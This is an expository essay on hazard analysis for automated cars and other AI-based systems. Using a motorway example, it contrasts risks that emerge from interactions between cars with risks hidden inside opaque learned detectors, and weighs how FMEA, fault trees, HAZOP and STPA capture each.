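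The target of one per billion comes from commercial aviation, where no catastrophic failure should occur in the operating life of an aircraft type. Whether cars need to meet it is a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the American rate for human drivers as just over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show at 95% confidence that they do no worse, automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident, which 1,000 cars averaging 30 miles per hour could do in just over a year. But Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the public will expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The same 1,000 cars would need about 114 years to show that they are 100 times safer.

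Hours of driving also overstate the evidence for a detector that has nothing to detect most of the time. The equivalent calculation for separate encounters with an obstacle shows that developers need about 3/p encounters without a miss to rule out a miss rate of p. Ruling out one miss in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and a car may drive for a very long time between stationary lorries.

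These figures assume a test without failures. If one failure occurs, the time needed rises from about 3/r to about 4.7/r. If the developers then correct the fault by retraining, they have a new component and, strictly speaking, must restart the test.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, which is doubtful for a detector whose errors depend on light and weather. A thousand cars driving the same road on the same bright afternoon provide much less evidence than a thousand hours of driving spread over a year.

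The test conditions must also match those of actual use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this means drawing the tests at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system, and having a reliable way to tell whether each test succeeded. This is difficult for any product. For systems that have to recognise unfamiliar objects, the National Academies committee says that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects in the tests are typical of those the system will meet.

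Finally, the component must not change. Three billion hours of evidence about one set of weights does not automatically apply to the next software update. Retraining can rearrange a network's internals, so the developers cannot show that the new version is safe by pointing to a small change in the design.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The 340,000-year figure assumes that the analyst knows only a system's test results. Aircraft are certified with less testing because engineers have also examined the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine the two kinds of evidence using conservative Bayesian inference. If analysts are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more.

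A short calculation shows where that multiplier comes from. Let p be the analysts' confidence, before testing, that the system can never fail, and let r be its failure rate if they are wrong. After n failure-free hours, the chance of another 10n is

(p + (1 − p)e^(−11rn)) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−rn)).

The result is about 96% when p is 0.95, even for the least favourable value of r, but it can be as low as 60% when p is 0.5. Most of the confidence in the first case existed before testing began, so the argument can be no stronger than the examination of the design.

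Engineers can further reduce the testing needed before deployment by seeking assurance for a short period of service at first, rather than for the system's whole lifetime. If the few systems in service will run for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough at first, and each year's safe operation then supports the next. This is called bootstrapping. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to it when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there is good reason for confidence at the start, but notes that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethically acceptable as long as the initial risk is already tolerable.

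This reply works for the cruise controller, whose code an engineer can read and check, but it is much weaker for the detector. The detector's developers know that it makes errors, so they must set p, the probability that it has no faults, to zero. The formula above then puts no lower limit on the chance of another 10n hours without failure.

They might instead start from a belief that its failure rate is very low, perhaps because an earlier version did well. That could shorten the test, but only if they had grounds for expecting the new version to behave like the old one, and examining the weights does not provide those grounds. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand most learned components well enough for this, so they propose system designs that trust these components as little as possible.

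## Why analyse the two kinds of risk separately?

A car maker that relied less on its detector would still have an unstable line of cars, and one that retuned its cruise controller would still have a detector that misses some parked lorries. The two problems clearly need different remedies. It is less obvious that they need different analyses, since one study of the whole motorway might find both. The argument for separate analyses has three premises:

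- An emergent hazard can go unnoticed even when analysts have a full description of every part.
- A hazard from an opaque part can go unnoticed even when they have a full description of every connection.
- Evidence that fills one of these gaps does not fill the other.

If all three hold, a team that has studied only the interactions or only the learned component cannot assume it has found hazards of the other kind.

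### What a full description leaves out

The unstable line of cars supports the premise about emergent hazards, but two cars would be enough to support it. The two cars fit a pattern Rushby describes in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. Engineers verify that parts A and B together have a property P, and that A and C together have a property Q. The finished system still lacks P, because nobody considered that C could affect how A and B interact.

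Engineers might verify that the cruise controllers of two cars on a motorway keep a safe gap between them, and that a car's detector overrides its cruise controller in time to stop for a fallen load. The cars could still collide. If they are travelling at 30 metres per second, 47 metres apart, when a load falls in front of the leading car, its detector works perfectly and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in just under four seconds. By the cruise controller's formula, the following car is then still moving at nearly 18 metres per second with about 7 metres left, and no car can stop in that distance. The following car's detector doesn't prevent the collision because it is designed to recognise stationary vehicles, and the car ahead has only just stopped. Every part has therefore met its specification when the cars collide.

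According to Rushby, such unforeseen interactions are why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

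The premise about opaque parts is easier to accept, since even a perfect diagram of the connections does not show when the detector will miss a lorry. How much this matters depends on how often learned components fail. Bloomfield and Rushby think many of the worst recent accidents, including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, came from unexpected interactions, sometimes triggered by a fault in one part. They still concentrate on component failures, because they consider current learned components unreliable enough to be a significant source of such failures.

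The premise about evidence is the most open to doubt. A large set of test images can show how often the detector misses lorries, but not how a line of cars reacts. To simulate how a slowdown grows among forty cars, a programmer has to supply the detector's error rate. A test of the complete system would cover both the detector's errors and the slowdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing complete systems of AI agents over many rounds of interaction, because failures that arise between agents often take time to build up.

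Relying on such a test alone is difficult because the test must be long. Suppose that the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000, and that one encounter with an obstacle in 100 happens during a traffic wave, when a miss is most dangerous. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in a million encounters. Testers would need about 3 million encounters for a 95% chance of observing the combination. For the same chance of observing each separately, they would need only about 30,000 encounters for a miss and 300 for a wave. Separate studies therefore need about a hundredth as many encounters, and they also show which part of the design to change. However, this reduction depends on misses and waves being unrelated, which may not be true.

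Closing both gaps would still not guarantee a complete analysis. Rushby identifies a further kind of ignorance, not knowing every property the finished system should have. Engineers can verify only the properties they have thought of, and the cars in the example had no requirement that slowdowns must not grow.

### Four combinations

A hazard can involve an unforeseen interaction, an opaque part, both or neither.

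| | One part is enough to create the hazard | The hazard needs an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts can read the parts involved** | Neither: a corroded brake pipe bursts and the car cannot stop. | Interaction only: a slowdown grows along a line of forty cruise controllers. |
| **Analysts cannot read a part involved** | Opacity only: a detector misses a parked lorry in low sun, and a car with no other traffic around it hits the lorry. | Both: a detector stops the car for a shadow, and the cruise controller of the car behind brakes too gently to avoid a collision. |

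According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, many losses still come from component failures, such as a burst pipe, although interactions between parts that work as designed are a growing cause.

Some real accidents are hard to classify. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The accident could be grouped with the burst pipe, on the view that an engineer could have traced the loose metal's path to the coolant channel, or called an interaction, because a safety feature caused it.

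The Uber accident in Arizona involved both kinds of risk. The car's software, which presumably included a learned component, kept changing its label for a woman with a bicycle. Burton and colleagues explain that each time the label changed, the rest of the system discarded its prediction of her path and started again. When the software identified an unavoidable collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking because its designers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms and assumed that an attentive operator would take over. The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking so that it would not conflict with the software under test.

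An analyst could have found the flaw in the path prediction without understanding why the labels changed. It would have been enough to list "the label may change several times in a few seconds" as a possible output and trace its effects through the conventional software. Finding out which scenes make the labels change would have required a different investigation, of the learned component.

### Two diagnostic questions

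To place a hazard in the table, an analyst can ask whether it would disappear if the part worked alone, and whether it would remain if engineers replaced the learned part with a documented one that had identical outputs.

"Alone" needs careful definition, because a brake pipe on a workbench endangers nobody. On the motorway, it can mean a single car with no other traffic. The burst pipe and the missed lorry are still dangerous there, but the growing slowdown disappears, and a car that stops for a shadow has nobody behind to hit it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting as multi-agent those risks that are absent when agents operate individually.

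Researchers can also investigate the question experimentally. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations of 15 scenarios in which the researchers kept the agents' roles, instructions and objectives fixed and changed only the conditions of interaction, such as who could communicate with whom or what the incentives were. If a harm appears or disappears when these conditions change, the interaction contributes to it. The agents may contribute too, since different agents might have behaved well under the same conditions, just as a line of cars with better cruise controllers would be stable.

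Replacing an opaque component with a readable one that behaves identically nearly always leaves the hazard in place. Suppose a car's detector misses pale lorries against a bright sky. Engineers replace it with a program containing the readable rule "ignore any object about as bright as the sky behind it", and the program gives the same output for every image. The brakes respond only to this output, so the car will hit the same lorries at the same speed. Opacity hid the hazard but did not cause the collisions. An engineer who read the rule would have seen the problem before anybody drove the car.

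The question is therefore useful for identifying what the analyst would learn from the replacement. She would learn when to expect a missed lorry, but nothing about the growing slowdown, because she could already read the cruise controller. This also means that a readable component is not automatically safer. Someone still has to read it, find the fault and correct it, and a readable detector that misses one lorry in 100 is more dangerous than an opaque one that misses one in 10,000.

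A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 shows why it is worth analysing the two kinds of risk separately. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a lorry crossing the car's path. If so, an analyst could have learned of the danger by asking what the designers had intended, without examining the system's weights. The investigators also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, which is a problem of interaction. Dobbe quotes Tesla's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which on its own makes the accident look like a case of opacity.

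Opacity may contribute to harm as well as hide hazards when people have to interpret a system's output. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, studied a planned warning system for sepsis in premature babies. A doctor who does not understand the reason for an alarm may order the wrong test. A replacement that gave the same alarms, with documentation that helped the doctor understand them, might prevent some harm. However, the model is a linear regression, a weighted sum that a developer can read easily. It is opaque to the doctor rather than the analyst, and its effect on the doctor belongs in the analysis of interactions.

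### Is opacity just emergence one level down?

One objection is that a neural network is itself a system of interacting parts. No single one of its many simple units accounts for the output, so the output is emergent by the definition used for the line of cars. Leveson's systems theory seems to support this view. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her description of complex systems as a hierarchy of levels, each with its own emergent properties. On this view, there is one kind of risk, which engineers meet at two levels.

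This is right about the network and weakens the premise about opaque parts. An analyst with the detector's weights has a full description of the connections both inside and outside it but still cannot foresee the missed detection, much as someone can know the rule every car follows without foreseeing the traffic wave.

The two levels nevertheless call for different work. Each cruise controller has a purpose and a specification, so an engineer can combine forty of them and derive what the line will do. An artificial neuron has neither, so she cannot list the ways it might depart from its specification. The detector as a whole has a defined input, output and task, so it is a sensible unit to test. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the levels similarly for AI agents, although it calls both "emergence". For behaviour within one agent, such as flattering its user, the object of study is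 the agent with its tools and surroundings, while for cascades through a population it is the population's dynamics.

The objection therefore implies that the two kinds of risk differ in level rather than in kind, and the level depends on where engineers draw the boundary of a component. This only slightly weakens the argument for analysing them separately, as long as engineers can draw such a boundary. The argument would be weaker if the car maker replaced both the cruise controller and the detector with one network that turned camera images directly into brake and throttle commands. Keeping a distance and avoiding obstacles would then interact inside an opaque part, where nobody could study the interaction separately. Analysts could still separate the interactions between cars from the workings of each car.

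### Does safety belong only to whole systems?

A different objection comes from Leveson's view that safety is emergent. If safety exists only in the whole system, a safety analysis of the detector would seem to have nothing to analyse. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her statement that safety is "a system property, not a component property", which engineers must control at the level of the system. Dobbe concludes that technical choices about a model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. *AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a phishing email. The email may be an ordinary request to click on a link, while the harm lies in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never receives.

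These arguments imply that nobody can certify a detector as safe in isolation, but some of its properties can still be studied that way. For a given image, whether the detector misses a lorry depends only on the detector, even though the car's speed and other safeguards affect whether the miss leads to a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow some exceptions and say that testing models is not useless. A reply to them, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Developers of general-purpose models also have to settle some questions before anyone has chosen a use, such as whether a model could evade human control. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety, in contrast to the "downstream" safety of a particular car on particular roads.

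Leveson's own methods also cover individual components. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her 2012 book, calls for a record of requirements from the high level down to each component, and *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists component safety requirements among the products of STPA. Once a detector has a safety requirement, analysts can investigate when the detector will violate it.

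It is harder to say how completely engineers can divide a system's safety into requirements for its parts, because a hazard such as a collision can't be defined in terms of a single part such as a brake. Rushby reports a proposal by Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman to give each component a local goal, so that the local goals plus an unknown remainder, X, add up to the system's goal. Engineers then try to make X small. When Black and Koopman (2009) divided goals this way for a partly automated vehicle, monitors on the subsystems caught some violations of the system's goals but missed others, so X was not zero. Rushby thinks the proposal oversimplifies how local goals combine when components interact.

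Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* outlines another option, which is to verify that a component has a property p, assuming its surroundings have a property q. For the detector, p might be that it finds 9,999 of every 10,000 stationary vehicles, and q that the lens is clean and the vehicle is visible from 60 metres. Opacity also makes this difficult, because nobody can tell from the weights whether q needs further conditions.

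Rismani and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they applied STPA to three AI systems. Developers had little insight into what their models had learned, which made it less useful to draw a boundary around the model. The researchers instead drew boundaries around the processes of developing and using it. They concluded that STPA works for AI but needs adapting to opacity, among other things. Although there were only three case studies, they suggest that opacity needs special attention even when an analysis starts from the whole system.

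The objection doesn't affect the premises about emergent hazards and evidence, but the premise about opaque parts must be stated more carefully, because whether a part creates a hazard always depends on its setting. The missed lorry counts as "opacity only" because the setting, one car on a road, is simple enough to take for granted. In a more complex setting, analysts have to study the system first to learn which of the detector's errors matter.

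### When the system changes the component's inputs

The two risks may also be impossible to separate because each affects the other. Burton and colleagues point out that an automated car's actions influence other road users, whose reactions become part of the scene the car must interpret. On the motorway, a traffic wave bunches the cars together, so the vehicle ahead hides the road until late, and hard braking tips the camera towards the ground.

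This does serious damage to the earlier estimate that a miss and a wave coincide once in a million encounters, which assumed that they were unrelated. The general rule is

P(miss and wave) = P(wave) × P(miss, given a wave).

If the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 in free-flowing traffic but one in 100 during a wave, a miss during a wave happens once in 10,000 encounters. The earlier estimate was too low by a factor of 100, although both tests behind it may have been accurate.

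The premise about evidence still holds, but in a weaker form. The two factors on the right need different evidence, since a traffic simulation can estimate the chance of a wave but only tests of the detector can measure its miss rate during one. However, the detector's testers have to learn from the traffic analysts which scenes to include, and the analysts need the detector's false alarm rate, because a car that brakes for a shadow can start a wave. Opacity makes this exchange less reliable. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the bunching, the tilted camera or the glow of brake lights causes misses, so the testers may leave out the condition that matters.

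Research on AI agents gives some reason to expect such combinations. Reid and colleagues argue that interaction both adds to the risks of single agents and changes them, because agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs and may reinforce each other's errors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own.

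The equation also assumes that the detector stays the same, but retraining can change it. Dobbe describes a version of this problem in software that predicts where crimes will happen. Police who already concentrate on certain districts make more arrests there, developers use the arrest records to retrain the model, and the bias in policing becomes part of the model. If the car maker retrained its detector on images from its own cars, the traffic waves would affect both the scenes the detector receives and how it responds to them. Analysts would then have to repeat both studies after each retraining.

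## What do methods that trace component failures capture and miss?

FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP date from the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers built most systems from mechanical and electrical parts. They are standard practice in many industries, according to *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for Finland's nuclear safety research programme. In all three, analysts look for a problem in one place, such as a failed part or a flow that departs from the designer's intention. This works well for the brakes, sensors and wiring in the motorway example, but less well for the traffic wave and the detector.

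### FMEA

In an FMEA, analysts who have failure data record how often each part fails in each way and how that affects the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of two connected amplifiers, either of which can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier breaks the circuit and the other takes over. In 5% it short-circuits and disables the whole system. The last 5% covers 28 rarer failure modes, which the analysts cautiously treat as equally serious. Only a tenth of each amplifier's failures are therefore treated as disabling the system, so the chance that a single failure disables it is 2 in 10,000. If the analysts had not separated the failure modes, they would have estimated 2 in 1,000.

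An FMEA of one car on the motorway might include these rows, assuming that a radar measures the gap to the car ahead:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sends no signal | Broken connector | The cruise controller cannot keep its distance |
| Radar | Reads 10 metres too long | Faulty calibration | At 30 metres per second, the car follows at 37 metres instead of 47 |
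| Brake pipe | Bursts | Corrosion | The car cannot stop |
| Camera | Sends no image | Loss of power | No emergency braking |
| Detector | Misses an obstacle | Unknown | No emergency braking |
| Detector | Reports an obstacle that is not there | Unknown | The car brakes hard, and the car behind may hit it |

The rows for the radar, brake pipe and camera are useful because each points to a remedy. Designers can protect the pipe from corrosion, add a second brake circuit, and make the car slow down and pull over if the radar or camera stops sending data.

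The table has no row for the slowdown that grows along the line of cars. When a car slows by 2.2 metres per second because the car ahead slowed by 2, its radar, controller and brakes have all worked as designed. A team could stretch the method by treating the controller's settings as a design fault and entering "slows 10% more than the car ahead" as a failure mode. But the effect column would then show only an extra 0.2 metres per second, which nobody would call critical. NASA points out that analysts consider faults one at a time in an FMEA, not in combination, and this hazard arises only in a long line of such controllers.

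### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, analysts choose an unwanted "top event" and list its possible immediate causes. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one is enough, or an AND gate if all must occur. They repeat this for each cause until they reach events they do not need to break down further. They use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. In one of Teikari's examples, either of two pumps can supply a tank on its own, and each can fail in four ways. The tree has 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets, each pairing a failure of one pump with a failure of the other.

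On the motorway, only emergency braking responds to stationary vehicles, so a simple tree for hitting a parked lorry has two gates:

- Car hits lorry = lorry stands in the lane AND car does not brake in time
- Car does not brake in time = camera sends no image OR detector misses the lorry OR brakes fail

Suppose that, each time a car meets a parked lorry, the camera has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being out of action, the brakes have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing, and the detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the lorry. Because these probabilities are so small, analysts can add them at an OR gate. The total is about 1 in 990, and the detector accounts for 99% of it, so better brakes would hardly reduce it. Ranking causes this way is one of the main benefits of fault trees. NASA reports that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event, and that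 fault trees have helped engineers cut the resources they use by as much as 40% without making the top event more likely.

Fault trees can also reveal some interactions. They often cross the boundaries between systems, which helps analysts notice when a backup depends on the same thing as the part it backs up. For the aircraft with lithium-ion batteries, a tree that traced the smoke-clearing system's power supply could have shown that a battery malfunction might disable that system.

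The traffic wave is harder to represent in a fault tree. Suppose the top event is that the 20th follower hits the 19th. Working back, the analyst finds that the 19th slowed by 12.2 metres per second because the 18th slowed by 11.1, and so on up to the front of the line, where a car slowed by 2. None of these slowdowns is a fault. A tree can include normal events, but its gates register only whether an event happens, and this hazard depends on how large each slowdown is. If the slowdowns were recorded only as "the car ahead slows", they would all occur on an ordinary day without a collision. NASA's handbook describes a similar difficulty with a valve that opens partway.

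The analyst could instead add a single event, "a slowdown grows until a car cannot brake hard enough". But she would already have to know about the wave, and she would need a calculation or simulation outside the tree to get the event's probability. She might discover the wave while working backwards, if she asked how 2 metres per second had become 12.2, but the procedure does not include that question. A fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. Teikari notes that the method also does not help her choose the top events. The choice is easier when the worst outcomes are few and obvious. According to NASA, analysts needed only three trees for the Minuteman missile, all for accidental or faulty launch or ignition.

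### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for plants in which fluids flow between tanks, pumps and reactors. A team divides the design into sections and pairs guide words with quantities such as flow or pressure, so that "less" and "flow" give the deviation "reduced flow". For each plausible deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes if the safeguards are inadequate. Teikari says a study needs at least four people and is likely to take several weeks.

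HAZOP gets closer to the traffic wave than the other two methods because a deviation can occur without a failure. A team could treat the slowdown that passes from one car to the next as a flow and fill in rows like these:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The follower does not slow | Radar failure | It may hit the car ahead |
| Late | The follower slows after a delay | Slow sensor processing | It gets too close and then brakes harder |
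| More | The follower slows more than the car ahead | Controller settings | The next car faces a bigger slowdown |
| Reverse | The follower speeds up | Radar tracks a car in the next lane | It closes in on the car ahead |

The team can find the amplified slowdown in the row for "more" only if it has included this flow in the study. A HAZOP based on one car's design documents would not include the flow, because no wire connects one car to the next. The team also needs a stated intention to compare the behaviour with. If the only stated intention is that a car must keep the required gap, a follower that slows by 2.2 metres per second instead of 2 may not count as a deviation.

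Even then, the table does not show how serious the problem is. The row would read "the next car faces a bigger slowdown" whether each car added 1% to the slowdown or 23%, as in the test with seven identical saloons. At 1%, a slowdown of 2 metres per second grows to only 2.4 by the 20th follower. At 23%, by the formula, it would grow enough to bring the 14th follower to a halt from 30 metres per second. The team would still have to do the calculation to find out whether the effect mattered.

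### A quarry of automated machines

In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat applied HAZOP and fault trees to machines that work together in an electric quarry. An excavator feeds rock to a crusher, and driverless haulers carry the crushed rock to a second crusher. A site management system keeps the haulers apart and gives them their tasks. The researchers wanted to cover emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that comes from the machines' individual actions and interactions.

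They divided the quarry into eight systems and adapted the guide words to messages between machines. "Late" meant that a message arrived too late to be useful, "more" that it went to too many receivers or contained excessive or repeated information, and "reverse" that the sender and receiver were swapped. They then used the hazards they found to build fault trees for human injury, machine damage and failure of the quarry's work. They judged communication failure to be the most vulnerable event. For example, a hauler that receives the wrong route might drive into an area where people are working.

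The study shows that these methods can cover the connections between machines if analysts treat each message as something that can go wrong. An FMEA of the hauler alone could easily miss the danger of a late message about the position of a wheel loader (a vehicle that scoops up rock). However, the causes in the published worksheets are all faults, human errors or conditions such as bad light. For example, the late message comes from a lost satellite signal, downtime or interference with the link.

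The quarry also has interactions more like the traffic wave. The crusher has to pause while the next hauler moves into position, and the excavator stops digging if the wait becomes too long. A delay can therefore spread from machine to machine while all of them work properly, but no row in the worksheets traces such a delay. Ul Muram and colleagues conclude that injury, damage and mission failure come from either a communication failure or a failure in one or more subsystem components. This is to be expected, since the methods led them to look for these causes. They give no probabilities and do not check their list against actual accidents, so it is hard to say how much they missed.

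Finding a hazard in this way does not guarantee a good remedy either. In one row, a hauler gets the wrong route because a person gave the wrong command. The recommended remedy is an efficient networking protocol, which would still deliver the wrong command.

### The detector as a single box

Another row in the quarry worksheets covers a camera that fails to detect an obstacle. The listed causes are poor lighting, a blind spot and an object too far away, and the recommendations are to add sensors and let the site manager take control. Someone familiar with cameras could have written this row with no knowledge of the software that interprets the images.

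Analysts of the motorway's detector are in the same position. A missed obstacle, a false alarm and a late warning are all forms of one failure mode, "wrong output", with no known mechanism. The team could reasonably guess that low sun is a cause, but a network may also have learned to rely on something few people would suspect, such as snow in the background. Researchers have adapted HAZOP to machine learning, which gives a team more questions to ask but does not supply the answers. NASA warns that an FMEA can become an exercise in filling out forms, as it would if the team replaced "unknown" with "poor lighting" in the detector's rows without learning more about the cause.

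Treating a component as a single box can be reasonable. NASA advises against dividing a valve into its hundred or more parts in a fault tree, because there is little or no failure data at that level. The single box works well for a valve because engineers have records of similar valves in similar service and know how valves wear out. They have no comparable record for the detector, and each retraining produces a new component.

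Some of this applies to conventional software too. Teikari says that its failure modes are generally unknown and that nobody can derive a failure probability for it, because software is deterministic. It is either correct or incorrect, and developers would fix any part they knew to be incorrect. He therefore recommends using software fault trees to look for logic errors, without assigning probabilities. Engineers did this for a Korean reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when readings such as pressure leave their safe range. They used HAZOP to find the modules most likely to contain defects, then built fault trees from those modules' standard logic blocks to locate the errors. An engineer could analyse the cruise controller in much the same way, but not the detector, which has no readable blocks from which to build a tree.

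Teikari's argument against probabilities is less convincing for the detector. The detector's developers know that it gets some images wrong and cannot simply fix it. It is deterministic, but the scenes a car encounters are partly random, so the detector has a miss rate for any given mix of scenes.

The difficulty is that this rate changes with the mix. Suppose the detector misses 1 lorry in 2,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 20 in low sun. If 1% of the test scenes have low sun, the overall miss rate is

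0.99 × 1/2,000 + 0.01 × 1/20 ≈ 1/1,000.

On a westbound road busy with evening commuters, the sun might be low in 10% of encounters. The same detector would then miss about 1 lorry in 180 overall, more than five times the rate in the fault tree. A valve's failure rate also depends on conditions, but engineers usually know which ones to allow for. Nobody can tell from the detector's weights that low sun matters, so the analyst cannot defend 1 in 1,000 as the rate for any particular road.

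In the amplifier example, the analysts counted every failure mode they had not studied as critical. A similarly cautious analysis of the detector would assume that any miss could happen at the worst moment, so a car should not rely on one detector. That is sound advice even if nobody knows why the detector misses things, and an obvious next step is to add another detector.

### Two detectors and their shared misses

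Suppose each car has two detectors and brakes if either reports an obstacle. In the fault tree, "detector misses the lorry" becomes an AND gate, because both must miss it. If each misses 1 lorry in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same lorry 1 time in 1,000,000.

If a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, the result is very different. One lorry in 10,000 then falls into a gap that both detectors have, so the pair is about 100 times worse than the tree suggests. More generally, if p is the miss rate of each detector and β is the fraction of its misses that the other shares,

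P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of misses in common (β) | Lorries that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers have long known about these failures in hardware, and call them common cause failures. In an example from NASA's handbook, three parts each fail 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing is 1 in a billion, but if 1% of failures have a common cause, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000. Adding parts helps little, because a shared cause disables the extra ones too. The handbook's rule of thumb is to allow for common causes whenever a design relies on identical active parts, such as pumps or motorised valves.

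NASA's list of common causes includes a design defect in every copy of a part and a harsh environment that affects all the copies at once. Training two detectors on the same data is like the design defect. If the images contain no overturned lorries, neither detector could learn what one looks like. If the annotators often forgot to label grey lorries against a grey sky, both detectors learned from the same mistakes. Both may also have picked up the same misleading clue from the background. Training the networks from different random starting weights removes none of these problems. It gives them different internals, but they may still behave alike, as Salay and colleagues noted.

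Training the detectors on separate data would probably reduce the weaknesses they share, but a difficult environment can still affect both. Suppose two detectors have the miss rates given above, 1 in 2,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 20 in low sun, and their misses are unrelated in any given light. In low sun, both miss the same lorry in 1 encounter in 400. If 1 encounter in 100 happens in low sun, double misses in low sun alone occur in 1 of every 40,000 encounters, 25 times the rate for detectors that miss independently across all encounters. A detector that used radar or lidar instead of a camera should be less vulnerable to low sun, though it might share other weaknesses, such as heavy rain.

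Analysts can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but they would have to measure it for newly trained detectors. By the earlier rule of 3/p, showing that fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 is shared takes about 3,000 misses by one detector, none of them shared by the other. At 1 miss per 1,000 lorries, that means about 3 million encounters, the same number needed to show directly that the pair misses fewer than 1 lorry in a million. The fault tree therefore reduces testing only if analysts assume that the detectors' misses are independent, which they have little reason to do for two networks trained on the same images.

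## What do methods that model control and interaction capture and miss?

A car can hit the one ahead even when its radar, detector and brakes all work. STPA and FRAM can both cover such accidents. With STPA, analysts look for dangerous commands, and with FRAM, they look for ordinary variation that spreads from one activity to another. Both methods help with the interactions between cars, but finding a traffic wave still takes a separate calculation, and neither method explains why a detector misses a pedestrian.

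### STPA on the motorway

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts name the losses, draw a boundary around what the designers can control, and list the hazards inside it. Rismani and colleagues illustrate the boundary with builders repairing a roof, who can put up a fence on that roof but not on the neighbour's. On the motorway, the loss is a collision and the hazard is a car that cannot stop in time. Analysts then turn the hazard into a safety constraint that every car must always be able to stop before it reaches whatever is ahead.

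Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and what each controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The cruise controller's control algorithm, which selects its commands, is its formula. Its process model, which represents the current state, consists of the gap and the two speeds. The diagram can also include people, such as the car maker's engineers, who send software updates to the cars and receive crash reports.

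Analysts then take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. They consider four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Detector: emergency braking | Cruise controller: change of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking when a person is in the car's path | No slowing when the car ahead slows |
| Given | Hard braking for a shadow, with another car 47 metres behind | Speeding up towards a fallen load |
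| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts 40 metres from a parked lorry | Slowing starts when the gap is already too short |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Braking ends while the car is still moving towards the lorry | Speeding up continues after another car cuts in |

A complete entry names the controller, the command, the type, the situation and the resulting hazard. The situation matters because it can determine whether the same command is safe. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop, so if the detector starts braking 60 metres from the lorry, the car stops in time. If braking starts at 40 metres, the car hits the lorry at 16 metres per second.

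Finally, analysts work through the control loop and write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. Feedback may be missing, late or wrong, the process model may not match the real situation, or the algorithm may be unsuitable. A correct command may also fail to reach the brakes. Each scenario leads to a safety requirement, such as a maximum delay for the radar signal.

### Conflicting commands and poor feedback

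The control structure shows that two controllers command the speed of the same car, so analysts have to consider what happens when their commands conflict. Suppose the detector stops the car five metres short of a fallen load, and its specification ends emergency braking once the car is stationary. The cruise controller then takes over. Because its radar tracks vehicles and detects none ahead, the cruise controller speeds the car up towards the load until the detector brakes again. This could repeat, with the car stopping a little closer to the load each time, even though both controllers follow their specifications. In *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, a thesis on a nuclear shutdown system, Song (2012) adds that when there are several controllers, analysts should also look for flaws in the communication between them.

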